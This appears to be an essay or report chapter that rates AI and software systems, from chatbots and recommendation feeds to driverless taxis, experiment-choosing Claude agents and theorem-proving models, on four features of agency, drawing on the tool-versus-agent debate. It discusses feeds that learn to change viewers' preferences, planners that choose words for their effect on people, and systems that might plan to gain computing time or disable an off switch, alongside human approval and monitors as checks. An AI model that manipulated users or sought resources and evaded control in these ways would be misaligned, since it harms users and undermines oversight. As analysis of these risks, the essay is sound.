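Someone choosing a health plan first has to realise that they need advice and phrase their question usefully. A chatbot might tell them to compare yearly costs and check that their doctor is covered. They then have to judge whether this advice is right and complete, look up their own prescriptions, choose a plan and enrol.

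Judging is the hardest part to do well, and some systems make it easier than others. A Wikipedia article has footnotes and a public record of every edit. A search engine puts several sources side by side, so a reader can notice when they disagree. A chatbot often gives one fluent answer, and a reader who knows little about the subject may have no way to tell a good one from a bad one. The person then still makes the decision, but adds little protection against mistakes. (If a program passes the answers straight to other software, even that protection disappears.)

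These jobs take the person little time when one answer is enough, but the time grows quickly when a task needs many look-ups. Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review, which we can illustrate with invented numbers. Suppose a physiotherapist wants to review the research on exercise for arthritic knees. They run a dozen searches, spend a minute on each of 150 abstracts, read 40 papers for ten minutes each and take three minutes to write notes on each paper. That comes to just over 11 hours, of which the search engine accounts for a few seconds, so a faster search engine would make no noticeable difference.

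A chatbot that summarises papers could help much more. If each summary takes three minutes to read instead of ten, the total falls to six and a half hours. But the physiotherapist still has to choose the papers, request each summary and decide what to look for next. A more agentic system would do all this itself. WebGPT, an early system that Chan and colleagues cited in 2023, could do so to some extent. If checking the finished review took two hours, the physiotherapist would save another four and a half hours.

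Some of those hours are useful, however. After reading fifteen papers, the physiotherapist might notice that most of the trials excluded people over 75, who make up most of the clinic's patients, and change the question. Someone who receives only the finished review might never learn about the exclusion unless the review included it.

The value of reference works is also very weak evidence of how useful a system that only answers would be for tasks that nobody could do by looking things up. An encyclopedia contains what people have already found out, so it can't supply the shape of a protein that no one has worked out or the proof of a theorem that no one has proved. A chatbot can sometimes combine facts into an answer that no page contains, but surveys of its value don't separate those answers from ones people could have looked up.

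### A feed that also only displays things

A recommendation feed, such as the stream of videos in a social media app, has an equally narrow output. It can't buy, send or delete anything, and the viewer can put the phone down. But its engineers train it on how people respond to what it shows them. The app records whether a viewer watches a video to the end or scrolls past, then adjusts the feed to favor choices that lead to more watching.

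What the feed learns to show depends greatly on how far ahead the engineers measure viewing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a viewer will watch ten minutes of cricket a day for as long as the app offers it. A clip about a celebrity feud would hold them for only six minutes today, but it would interest them enough to watch 15 minutes about the feud on each of the next six days. If the engineers reward the feed for today's viewing, it will learn to show cricket, which gets ten minutes rather than six. If they reward it for the week's total, it will learn to show the feud, because 6 + (6 × 15) = 96 minutes is more than 7 × 10 = 70. The system would then be changing what the viewer likes, without anyone having instructed it to, because that increases the total.

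Chan and colleagues point out that even simple predictive algorithms can shift users' interests instead of getting better at predicting, depending on how developers train them. If developers score a click predictor only on old records, influencing people can't improve its score, because the clicks have already happened. But if a company runs several versions for a month and keeps the most accurate one, it may end up with the version that made its users more predictable.

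Limiting a system to displaying content therefore restricts how directly it can affect the world, but doesn't guarantee that it is only weakly goal-directed. If a chatbot's developer rewarded replies that brought people back the next day, the chatbot would become more like the feed, even though it still only answered questions.

People do value feeds, or at least services that contain them. Brynjolfsson puts the median payment people would need to give up Facebook at $37.76 a month, or about $450 a year, three times the figure for Wikipedia. This evidence is better than the search estimate in one respect, because some participants actually had to give up Facebook. But Facebook also includes messages and news from friends, so the feed accounts for only part of the value. We also can't tell from the payment whether people are glad of the time they spend there.

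### Ratings

| System | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning | Best evidence of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Low | Low | Low | Low | Median of about $150 a year to give it up |
| Search engine | Low | Low | Low | Low | Median of $17,530 a year to give up all search engines, from surveys |
| Chatbot that only answers | Medium | Low | Low | Low | About half of ChatGPT messages are asking, and users rate these best |
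| Recommendation feed | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Median of about $38 a month to give up Facebook, which is more than a feed |

The chatbot is rated medium for underspecification because a user can ask a vague question and leave it to work out what a good answer should cover. Its low rating for goal-directedness is less clear-cut, since developers train it towards replies that score well. A low rating would be wrong for a chatbot whose developer rewarded it for getting users to return.

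The feed rates medium on directness because it picks each video without anyone asking, though the viewer still decides whether to watch. Its ratings for goal-directedness and planning assume that engineers train it on viewing over weeks or months. A feed that listed friends' posts, newest first, would rate low on all four features.

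## Route planners and driverless cars

Software can help with a road journey at very different levels of agency. A route planner such as Google Maps shows a route for a person to drive, while a driverless taxi plans the route and drives it. Because the task is the same, this comparison isolates what the extra agency adds better than most.

A route planner stores the road network as junctions joined by stretches of road, and gives each stretch a number, such as the minutes it would take in current traffic. It then builds routes from the starting point, extending the most promising ones first. Suppose a driver heading for the airport can take either the city centre for 9 minutes and then roadworks for 14, or the ring road for 12 minutes and then a link road for 8. The planner compares whole routes, so it displays the ring road, which takes 20 minutes in total against 23 through the centre,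 even though its first stretch is slower.

### Karnofsky's argument from Google Maps

Karnofsky used Google Maps as a model for safe AI in emails to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, in May and June 2011. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) were debating the value of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of very intelligent AI. Karnofsky imagined an AI with general intelligence that worked like a route planner, and sketched a program for it:

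1. Work out from the user's request how to score outcomes.
2. Go through the possible actions and predict the outcome of each from a fixed set of data.
3. Score each predicted outcome and keep the best action.
4. Report that action to the user, with displays of its likely consequences.

A route planner has no component that drives the route it suggests. Karnofsky wrote that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you connect the two, which he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

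Karnofsky published the argument on LessWrong in May 2012, and the discussion thread *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints this part of the post. His most important claim is that nearly all modern software calculates and executes in separate steps, so programmers can replace the instructions to execute with instructions to display. Watson, IBM's quiz program, gave its answers aloud on the television show *Jeopardy!*, but it could also list its top candidates with a score for each. Karnofsky argued that such a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but would have no reason to trick anyone, because neither step involves maximising anything in the world.

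Some people had objected that a planner needs data, and that collecting data is already a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that a tool can take its existing data as given. If more would help, it can display what to collect and why, and leave a person to decide. (*Tools versus agents*, an early response on LessWrong, raised a separate worry, that a displayed plan can be dangerous in itself.)

Tallinn had accepted in 2011 that such a planner was possible, but doubted that people would use it only for planning. Anyone could write a short program that repeatedly asked the planner for the best action and carried it out. Rival groups would also want to cut the time their systems spent waiting for a human. Tallinn saw a chance of under 10%, and probably under 1%, that the first general AI would be a planner without side effects and that nobody would use it to build another kind. Karnofsky expected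 people to wait until they were very confident that software was safe before connecting it to something that acts. By the end, Karnofsky thought their disagreement had more to do with how people would behave than with computer science.

Karnofsky later became less confident that tools were the natural way to build AI. He announced the change in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) and explained it in a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. With reinforcement learning, an effective agent seemed easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He still saw potential in the tool approach, but now saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

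### Is a search for the best route already agency?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied to Karnofsky in 2012. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (West, 2023) summarises two of his main points, that tool AI is far from simple and that it isn't obvious people should or will develop advanced AI that way.

The first point is that the steps that look easy in Karnofsky's program can be hard. Even Google Maps can't check every possible route, and on harder problems a planner has to use a shortcut to find a good answer, so the choice of shortcut partly determines the answer. Reporting the answer may be harder still. A driver can check a route at a glance, but the full reason for a chess program's move may be a tree of billions of positions. To make such a plan understandable, a system would need to predict what each explanation would lead its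 user to believe. It would then be choosing its words for their effect on a person rather than just displaying a result.

On the second point, Yudkowsky observed that much software acts directly instead of advising anyone. A car's stability control corrects a skid itself, and trading programs place their own orders. Programmers were also generally more interested in self-driving cars than in better maps, and that interest was a good predictor of what companies went on to build. The worry about explanations applies much less to route planners, whose output is simple enough to draw as a line on a map.

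LessWrong users then argued about whether a route planner is partly an agent. *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* suggests that an agent has its own goals while a tool has goals that someone else set. It then asks what difference this makes inside a machine if both are optimising for the same thing. Some users thought the search makes a planner partly an agent, because the planner picks its output by comparing predicted consequences, as an agent does. Others thought safety depended on whether a system affects the world without explicit instructions.

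The four features make this dispute easier to settle, because the two sides have different features in mind. A route planner searches for the best route, which takes some planning and some goal-directedness. Its impact is not direct, because it leaves the driver to act on the result.

What the planner searches through also matters. A simple route planner compares routes on a map by how many minutes they take. It has no model of the driver, so the driver's likely reaction to a route can't improve that route's score. Suppose the company instead scored each display by whether drivers then stopped at restaurants that had paid for advertising. The planner would still only show a map, but it would choose displays for their effect on people, as the recommendation feed in the previous section does.

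A route planner can look more persistent than it is. When a driver misses a turn, the planner calculates a new route from the car's current position. It does the same when the driver leaves the route on purpose to buy petrol, and if the driver turns the phone off, it does nothing to resume the journey.

### Why people prefer to be driven

Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that people ultimately want to be at their destination without having driven there, rather than to get good advice from Google Maps. Branwen expects this preference alone to favour agents in most fields, and separately argues that agents also learn better.

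The essay's argument about speed rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the total time and the software becomes *s* times faster, then

$$\text{overall speed-up}=\frac{1}{h+\dfrac{1-h}{s}}$$

In an invented example, an emergency service takes 60 seconds to send an ambulance. Software spends 30 seconds choosing the vehicle and route, and a dispatcher spends 30 seconds checking and confirming the choice. Making the software ten times faster cuts the total to 33 seconds, which makes the service about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the software took no time at all, the total would be 30 seconds, so the service can't become more than twice as fast while the dispatcher's step remains. Whether to remove that step depends on how many wrong addresses the dispatcher catches, which this calculation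 leaves out.

An ordinary drive is a more extreme case, because the software already takes only a moment and the person does nearly all the work. A planner that finds a commuter a 27-minute route to replace a 30-minute one saves three minutes, and even a perfect planner might not save many more. A driverless taxi on the same roads could also take 27 minutes, but the commuter could spend them reading or sleeping. The gain from agency therefore depends on whether the researcher measures the length of the trip or the attention it takes. A taxi with a human driver frees the same 27 minutes, so a driverless one has to be cheaper, safer or more readily available to improve on it.

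Chai and Railton raise the problem of split-second emergencies. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about 20 metres in one and a half seconds. If a person needs that long to read a warning and brake, a system that could only display the warning would often be too late, however quickly it detected the danger.

Branwen concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the possibility of one fault affecting a whole fleet could slow the move to agents. In 2023, West credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Branwen's prediction was proving more accurate, because companies were turning these systems into agents as fast as they could. Driverless cars are now on the roads, but they haven't made route planners obsolete, since most people still drive themselves.

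### What driverless taxis now deliver

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo, a driverless car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, was giving more than half a million rides a week. Connecting the planner to the car wasn't easy, as Karnofsky predicted in 2011, but developers were clearly tempted to do it.

The largest safety comparison comes from Waymo itself and covers about 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. An 82% reduction implies that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,026. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) reports an even wider gap for pedestrians and cyclists.

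A company stands to gain from such a figure, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, published one in July 2026. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* compared crashes per mile for Waymo's cars and human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. It counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, because human drivers rarely report a scraped bumper while driverless car companies record even minor bumps.

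According to Carrier Management (2026), the researchers judged which of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles met that standard, and kept about 22%. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years (2021 to 2024), as Smart Cities Dive reported. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) adds that the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

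The cars had 64 crashes, compared with about 203 expected at the human rate, and chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large. The more serious doubts are that the researchers had to decide from written descriptions which crashes a person would have reported, and that Waymo's cars may have driven on different types of road or in different weather than people did. The advantage also varied between cities, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human one, though the sample there was small. Even so, two analyses by different authors, covering different periods, found nearly the same reduction in injuries, which is good evidence that the cars are safer than the average driver where they operate.

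The crash figures don't cover everything that can go wrong. Fortune reported that California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways on November 11, 2026. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the state acted because three cars had driven into restricted construction zones on separate occasions and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. The state called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept running on city streets.

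About a week later, Waymo issued two safety recalls, which for software faults like these mean an update to the program. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police gave hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the whole fleet. Waymo had already updated the software for the second fault but was still working on the first. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault, so a count of crashes wouldn't have included these incidents. The closed-lane problem was also a recurring one. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* covers an earlier recall in 2026, after cars had passed signs showing that a ramp was closed.

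A route planner with out-of-date information could also easily direct someone onto a closed ramp. The driver would usually see the cones, go another way and lose only a few minutes. In a driverless taxi, the software that chose the ramp also has to recognise the closure. Because every car runs similar software, a gap in that ability can affect the whole fleet at once, which Branwen conceded could happen. These events also count against Karnofsky's expectation that people would let software act only when they were very confident of its safety. Waymo had strong evidence of safety overall, but not in this situation.

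### When many drivers follow the same directions

A route planner has an effect only when people drive the routes it displays, but large numbers of people do. Branwen points out that this can greatly change traffic and may make driving in an area much worse. The essay mentions Braess's paradox, in which adding a road to a network slows everyone down even though each driver takes the quickest route available.

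Suppose 3,000 commuters drive from a suburb to a city each morning. The northern route crosses a narrow bridge and then follows a wide motorway. The southern route follows another motorway and then crosses a second narrow bridge. Each motorway takes 35 minutes however busy it is, while each bridge takes one minute for every 100 cars that use it. With 1,500 drivers on each route, each bridge takes 15 minutes, so everyone's journey takes 50 minutes.

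A one-minute back street connects the far end of the first bridge to the start of the second. Hardly anyone uses it until a route planner starts showing it. For the first driver, the new route takes 15 + 1 + 15 = 31 minutes, so the recommendation is correct. But as others receive the same correct advice, both bridges fill up. Once all 3,000 drivers use the back street, each bridge takes 30 minutes and the journey takes 61, which is 11 minutes longer than before, even though every driver has followed the best available advice. Nobody can save time by switching back alone, because a bridge and a motorway would now take 30 + 35 = 65 minutes.

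The example shows that this can happen, but not how often. Branwen's evidence is that people regularly accuse Google Maps and Waze, another navigation app, of causing such problems, especially in Los Angeles. Route planners can also relieve congestion by steering drivers around it, so they could reduce or worsen a city's congestion overall.

A planner could avoid the trap by not showing the back street, or by scoring routes on the total time of all drivers instead of each driver's own. That might make everyone better off, but the planner would sometimes show a driver a route that wasn't the fastest for them. It would then be using its advice to individuals to pursue a goal for the whole city, which would make it more goal-directed even though its output would still be a line on a map. Driverless taxis would have the same problem if each car chose its own fastest route, because they would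 fill the same bridges.

### Ratings

| System | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning | Best evidence of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Median of $3,648 a year to give up digital maps, from surveys |
| Driverless taxi | Medium | High | High | Medium | More than half a million Waymo rides a week, with 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the IIHS study |

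Both systems rate medium on underspecification because the user gives only a destination, but the road network and traffic law leave few ways to get there. They rate medium on planning because the turns in a route depend on one another, though only within one trip. The planner's low rating for directness is for a single user, and would understate the effect of the same advice on a whole city.

A driverless taxi can't do without directness of impact, though its developers could reduce the other features somewhat. A shuttle on a fixed loop doesn't choose a route, and a taxi could display three routes and let the passenger pick one before setting off. But either vehicle would still have to steer and brake without human approval.

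The driverless taxi is highly goal-directed, because the goal of reaching the destination safely explains nearly everything it does on the way. But that goal is narrow. The rider sets it by choosing one address, and it ends when the rider gets out. The argument that agents will seek power therefore applies only weakly to the taxi, even though the taxi can injure people directly.

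## Protein structure prediction and AI systems that choose their own experiments

AlphaFold can often predict the shape of a protein that nobody has studied in a laboratory, and it has about as little agency as a search engine. Other AI systems now choose which experiments to run next, and some researchers expect them to learn more than systems like AlphaFold ever could.

### What AlphaFold does

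A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding a protein's shape in a laboratory, for instance by firing X-rays at a crystal of it, can take months or years. To predict the shape, AlphaFold needs only the sequence of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters.

AlphaFold 2, released in 2021, first searches databases for similar proteins in other species and lines up their sequences. If position 112 tends to change whenever position 40 does, the two probably touch in the folded protein, because a change on one side of a contact often works only with a matching change on the other. A neural network combines many such clues with patterns it learned from structures laboratories had already solved, and outputs coordinates for each atom.

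It also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. A score above 90 means the prediction for that part is probably very accurate. A score below 50 often means the part has no fixed shape. A biologist who cares only about the pocket where a drug might bind can check the scores there.

Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute offer more than 200 million predicted protein structures in a free database. By late 2025, according to Google DeepMind, over three million researchers had used it. The company also cites an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, in which researchers who used AlphaFold 2 increased their submissions of new experimental structures by over 40%. Some of that increase may have another cause, since laboratories that were already expanding may have adopted the program sooner. Still, the increase suggests that the predictions help people do experiments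 and don't just replace them.

The Innovative Genomics Institute reports that Jennifer Doudna and colleagues found previously unidentified Cas13 enzymes by combining AlphaFold 2 structures with older software. Cas13 is an enzyme in CRISPR, a family of bacterial defences against viruses that biologists have turned into gene-editing tools. Biologists usually look for relatives of a known enzyme by searching for similar sequences, but this can miss distant relatives because sequences change faster than shapes during evolution.

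In that project, people rather than AlphaFold decided that new Cas13 enzymes were worth finding and worked out how to use the structures to look for them. People also have to test what an enzyme does, because its shape alone rarely shows this. Jonah Cool of Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that AlphaFold's achievement was "incredible", but that Anthropic instead aimed to have AI work with teams throughout the scientific process.

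### Why choosing the data helps

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen argues for agents partly on economic grounds but puts more weight on learning. Most data teaches a system very little, because it resembles what the system already predicts well. A program that has seen thousands of dog photos learns almost nothing from another one, but it can learn a lot from a photo of an animal it can't classify. A system that picks its next example, computes for longer on hard cases or runs a new experiment should therefore learn more from the same resources.

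The advantage of choosing experiments is greatest when existing data contains almost no successes. A robot arm that moves at random will hardly ever grip an object, so a record of random movements contains almost nothing about gripping. An arm that tries its best guess and adjusts to the result can gradually learn to grip. AlphaGo reached professional level by learning from records of human games, but became superhuman by playing against itself, which produced positions that no human game had contained.

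The gain can be large. For example, a laboratory might have 1,024 doses of a drug, numbered from weakest to strongest. Every dose above some threshold works and every dose below it fails. The laboratory knows that the strongest dose works and wants to find the weakest one that does. It tests dose 512. If that dose works, the answer is between 1 and 512, and if it fails, the answer is between 513 and 1,024. Either way, 512 candidates remain. Each further test can halve the number again, so ten tests leave only one candidate, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

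If the laboratory instead tests doses in random order, it needs results for both the weakest dose that works and the dose just below it to be certain of the answer. On average, the later of those two comes up two-thirds of the way through the list, after about 683 tests. Narrowing the threshold to eight candidates takes about 230 random tests, compared with seven chosen ones. In general, halving the error roughly doubles the number of random tests but adds only one chosen test. Branwen cites the mathematical form of this result, in which choosing the examples reduces the number needed for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

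The gain depends on the doses being in order, so that each result gives information about many other doses. If the laboratory instead had 1,024 unrelated chemicals, only one of which worked, each failure would rule out only that chemical, and no method of choosing would beat random order. Unreliable results also reduce the gain, because one wrong result early on sends all later tests to the wrong part of the list.

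The halving method also needs very little agency, because it is a short, fixed rule that a technician could follow by hand. Branwen is right that choosing data can help enormously, but that doesn't mean the chooser must be an agent.

### The search for a new enzyme system

A fixed rule is harder to write when nobody knows what a good answer will look like. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced an enzyme system that Claude agents had found "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

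The scientists asked the agents to find new systems involving reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents searched a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input and took 949 agent sessions. The agents scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to review.

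An agent found the new system during a side investigation. It was reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria when it noticed a repeating pattern. Before reporting the find, it counted the copies of the pattern, checked whether any known system looked similar and searched earlier papers. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that conventional search programs miss such anomalies because they sort results by features people defined in advance. Human experts can notice unexpected patterns, but they can't read billions of sequences.

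Anthropic's scientists then did the laboratory work and found that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs, a little like the guides in CRISPR. They haven't shown that the enzyme is active, and its function was still unknown in early October.

A biologist then disputed how independent the discovery was. Mario Rodríguez Mestre had worked on the system for four years at the University of Copenhagen, with a team that often used Claude, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026). Mestre called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" as the team's unpublished work in a CNN story by Hunt (2026), *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said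 that it hadn't trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't see them, according to a New York Times story that also ran as The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

If people did steer the search, the agents' freedom to choose explains less of the result. Even if Anthropic's account is entirely right, this was one search with no comparison, so we don't know what a few biologists could have found in the same database with good software and a similar budget.

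Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude designed small proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded on 14. Between 22% and 35% of its individual designs worked, compared with 10–15% in a typical project. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, Claude chose where on each target to bind but used existing design and folding programs for much of the work. The agent's tools therefore included low-agency predictors. Anthropic also gave the models up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which may explain part of the improvement over typical projects.

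### Choosing AI experiments

The best comparison with human experts comes from AI research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose experiments, separately from how well they carry them out. They wrote eight open-ended tasks and kept the details secret so that models couldn't train on them. A sample task, which they published but didn't use, is to select 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) from about five billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts high-quality text as accurately as possible.

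The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. In every run, the same coding agent writes the code, executes it on one H100 chip and reports the results. The Researcher then designs the next experiment, and so on until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, to do the Researcher's job under the same limits and without AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

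A system that reaches the expert's result in half the chip time scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, while the experts' cost $9,123, including their pay. The leading models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The tasks suited the models in some ways, because each came with a quick and reliable measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the score of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. The strongest experts were also better at judging whether an improvement was real. They first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Neither the models nor the experts were very original. Jaffe and Sherburn classified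 540 final submissions from models and found no component that was new to the literature, and the experts' submissions had none either.

TasteVal tests only part of Branwen's argument. The models and the experts all chose their own experiments, so the result shows that a model can choose better than a person, but not how much either gains over a system that learns from fixed data. It also suggests that a laboratory would lose a lot of efficiency by insisting that people choose experiments unaided. The loss might be much smaller if people approved a model's choices instead.

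### What approval costs

Choosing an experiment to gain information is a limited form of agency, because the system needs to decide what would be worth knowing but doesn't need to be able to carry out the experiment. In TasteVal, the Researcher couldn't run experiments, and a separate monitoring model checked each proposal before the coding agent saw it. When Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do the whole job alone, it scored 0.80, compared with 0.84 under the divided arrangement. The difference is well within the margin of error, so there is no sign that dividing the work reduced performance. But the monitor and the coding agent were both AI systems that responded quickly, and a person in either role might be slower.

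How much human approval slows research depends mainly on how long an experiment takes compared with the wait. If a laboratory test takes three weeks, waiting a day for a biologist to approve it adds about 5%. The same wait matters more for shorter computer experiments. Suppose an expert's choices need 40 hours of chip time, while a model gets the same result in 17 hours with ten experiments. If each experiment waits 15 minutes for approval, the total is still under 20 hours. If each waits 12 hours, the total is 137 hours, and the model is no longer faster. It would still save chip time, provided other people could use the chip during the waits.

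Approving experiments in batches can reduce the delay. In the drug example, the laboratory could test 31 evenly spaced doses at once, which would narrow the threshold to 32 candidates, then test 31 more to find it exactly. This would take 62 tests instead of ten, but only two approvals instead of ten. Batching is worthwhile when tests are cheap and the approver is busy, but not when each test uses up a rare sample.

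Having a person approve every step of the DNA search would have been impractical. At five minutes for each of the 949 sessions, approval would have taken about 79 hours, nearly four times as long as the search itself. A cautious approver might also have rejected the side path that led to the discovery. But reading a DNA database harms nobody, so people could approve the database and the tools once, let the agents read anything in it, and review the 19 reports. This would keep nearly all of the gain. The same freedom would be reckless if the agents were choosing which drugs to give patients.

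For some research tasks, a fixed procedure is better than an agent's discretion. Anthropic describes a test in which several AI agents had to retrieve virus sequences from a public database. Even the strongest models weren't consistently accurate enough, but accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the researchers added a program that did the retrieval in fixed steps.

A fixed rule might also handle more of the choosing if it had a good predictor. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess, which repeats the last score, and the best accuracy that random variation allows. A simple program could use such predictions to pick the experiments with the most uncertain results, though uncertain results aren't always important, and a person could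 approve the list. TasteVal didn't test this arrangement, so it is unclear how close it would come to matching a model that chooses freely.

Waiting for a person to approve each step removes most of the gain when a system learns through a very large number of quick steps, each of which depends on the last. Nobody could approve every move AlphaGo made while playing itself, or every small adjustment of a robot arm. AlphaGo's moves didn't need approval because they affected nothing outside the computer. A robot arm can break things, but engineers can limit its force and reach before it starts practising.

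### Ratings

| System | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning | Best evidence of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | Low | Low | More than 200 million predicted structures and over three million users |
| Claude DNA search | High | Low | High | High | One new enzyme system in 21.5 hours, with its function unknown and its priority disputed |
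| TasteVal Researcher (Opus 5.5) | Medium | Low | High | High | 2.3 times as efficient with chip time as the best human experts |

AlphaFold rates low on underspecification because every request has the same form and the program handles each one the same way. The DNA search rates high because the agents started from a broad request and created their own tasks. TasteVal's Researcher has less freedom, since it receives a defined problem and detailed rules. The DNA search and the Researcher both rate high on planning because their next steps depend on what they have already found.

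The DNA agents and the Researcher have low ratings for directness because the agents read data and wrote reports, and the Researcher ran its experiments on a single chip. If the same models were connected to an automated laboratory and no person approved the experiments, the rating would rise to medium or high, depending on what the laboratory could make.

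## AI systems that prove theorems

Mathematical research doesn't require a laboratory, and a new theorem changes nothing until somebody uses it. An AI system can therefore do original mathematics while having almost no direct effect on the world.

### The October 2026 release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

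OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and reported special cases for another 27%, as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, explain. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed. One 199-page paper concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros in question all lie in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis places them on its centre line. Nobody had been able to rule them out of more than a narrowing sliver of the strip, but the model's proof ruled out an eighth of it on each side. (This paper took more than the usual procedure, so the three-hour average is probably a poor guide to its cost.)

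OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that more errors would probably turn up.

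The model produced nothing publishable on about nine in ten problems, but the work was still cheap compared with many research grants that settle less. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, 4,000 attempts would cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem with a result.

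### Agency in effects and agency in reasoning

From the outside, OpenAI's model looks like a question-answering system. A person enters a problem, and some hours later the model returns a proof for people to read. It affects the world about as indirectly as a search engine does.

To prove a hard theorem, a mathematician might try a simple case, guess a more general statement that would imply the theorem, find a counterexample, repair the guess and divide what remains into smaller claims. A model that reasons at length can do the same. This is very different from looking something up, because each choice depends on earlier ones and nearly all of them are made in order to prove the theorem.

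A system can therefore have a lot of agency in its reasoning and very little in its effects. Three of the four features of agency (long-term planning, goal-directedness and underspecification) can be high in a system that only reasons, since a theorem can be a goal and a line of argument can be a plan. The fourth, directness of impact, concerns effects and can still be low.

Those three features are more worrying when the plans include events in the world. A plan that contains only mathematical steps can't include disabling an off switch. But more computing time would help prove almost any theorem, so a system that could also plan how to get more time would have a reason to do it. A high rating for planning doesn't measure what the system can consider or what it can affect, and both matter.

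OpenAI's announcement doesn't list the tools the model could use. Scientific American reported that the company's earlier model for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, could reason for hours without tools or the internet. Long reasoning therefore doesn't require such access, although many developers provide it because it helps.

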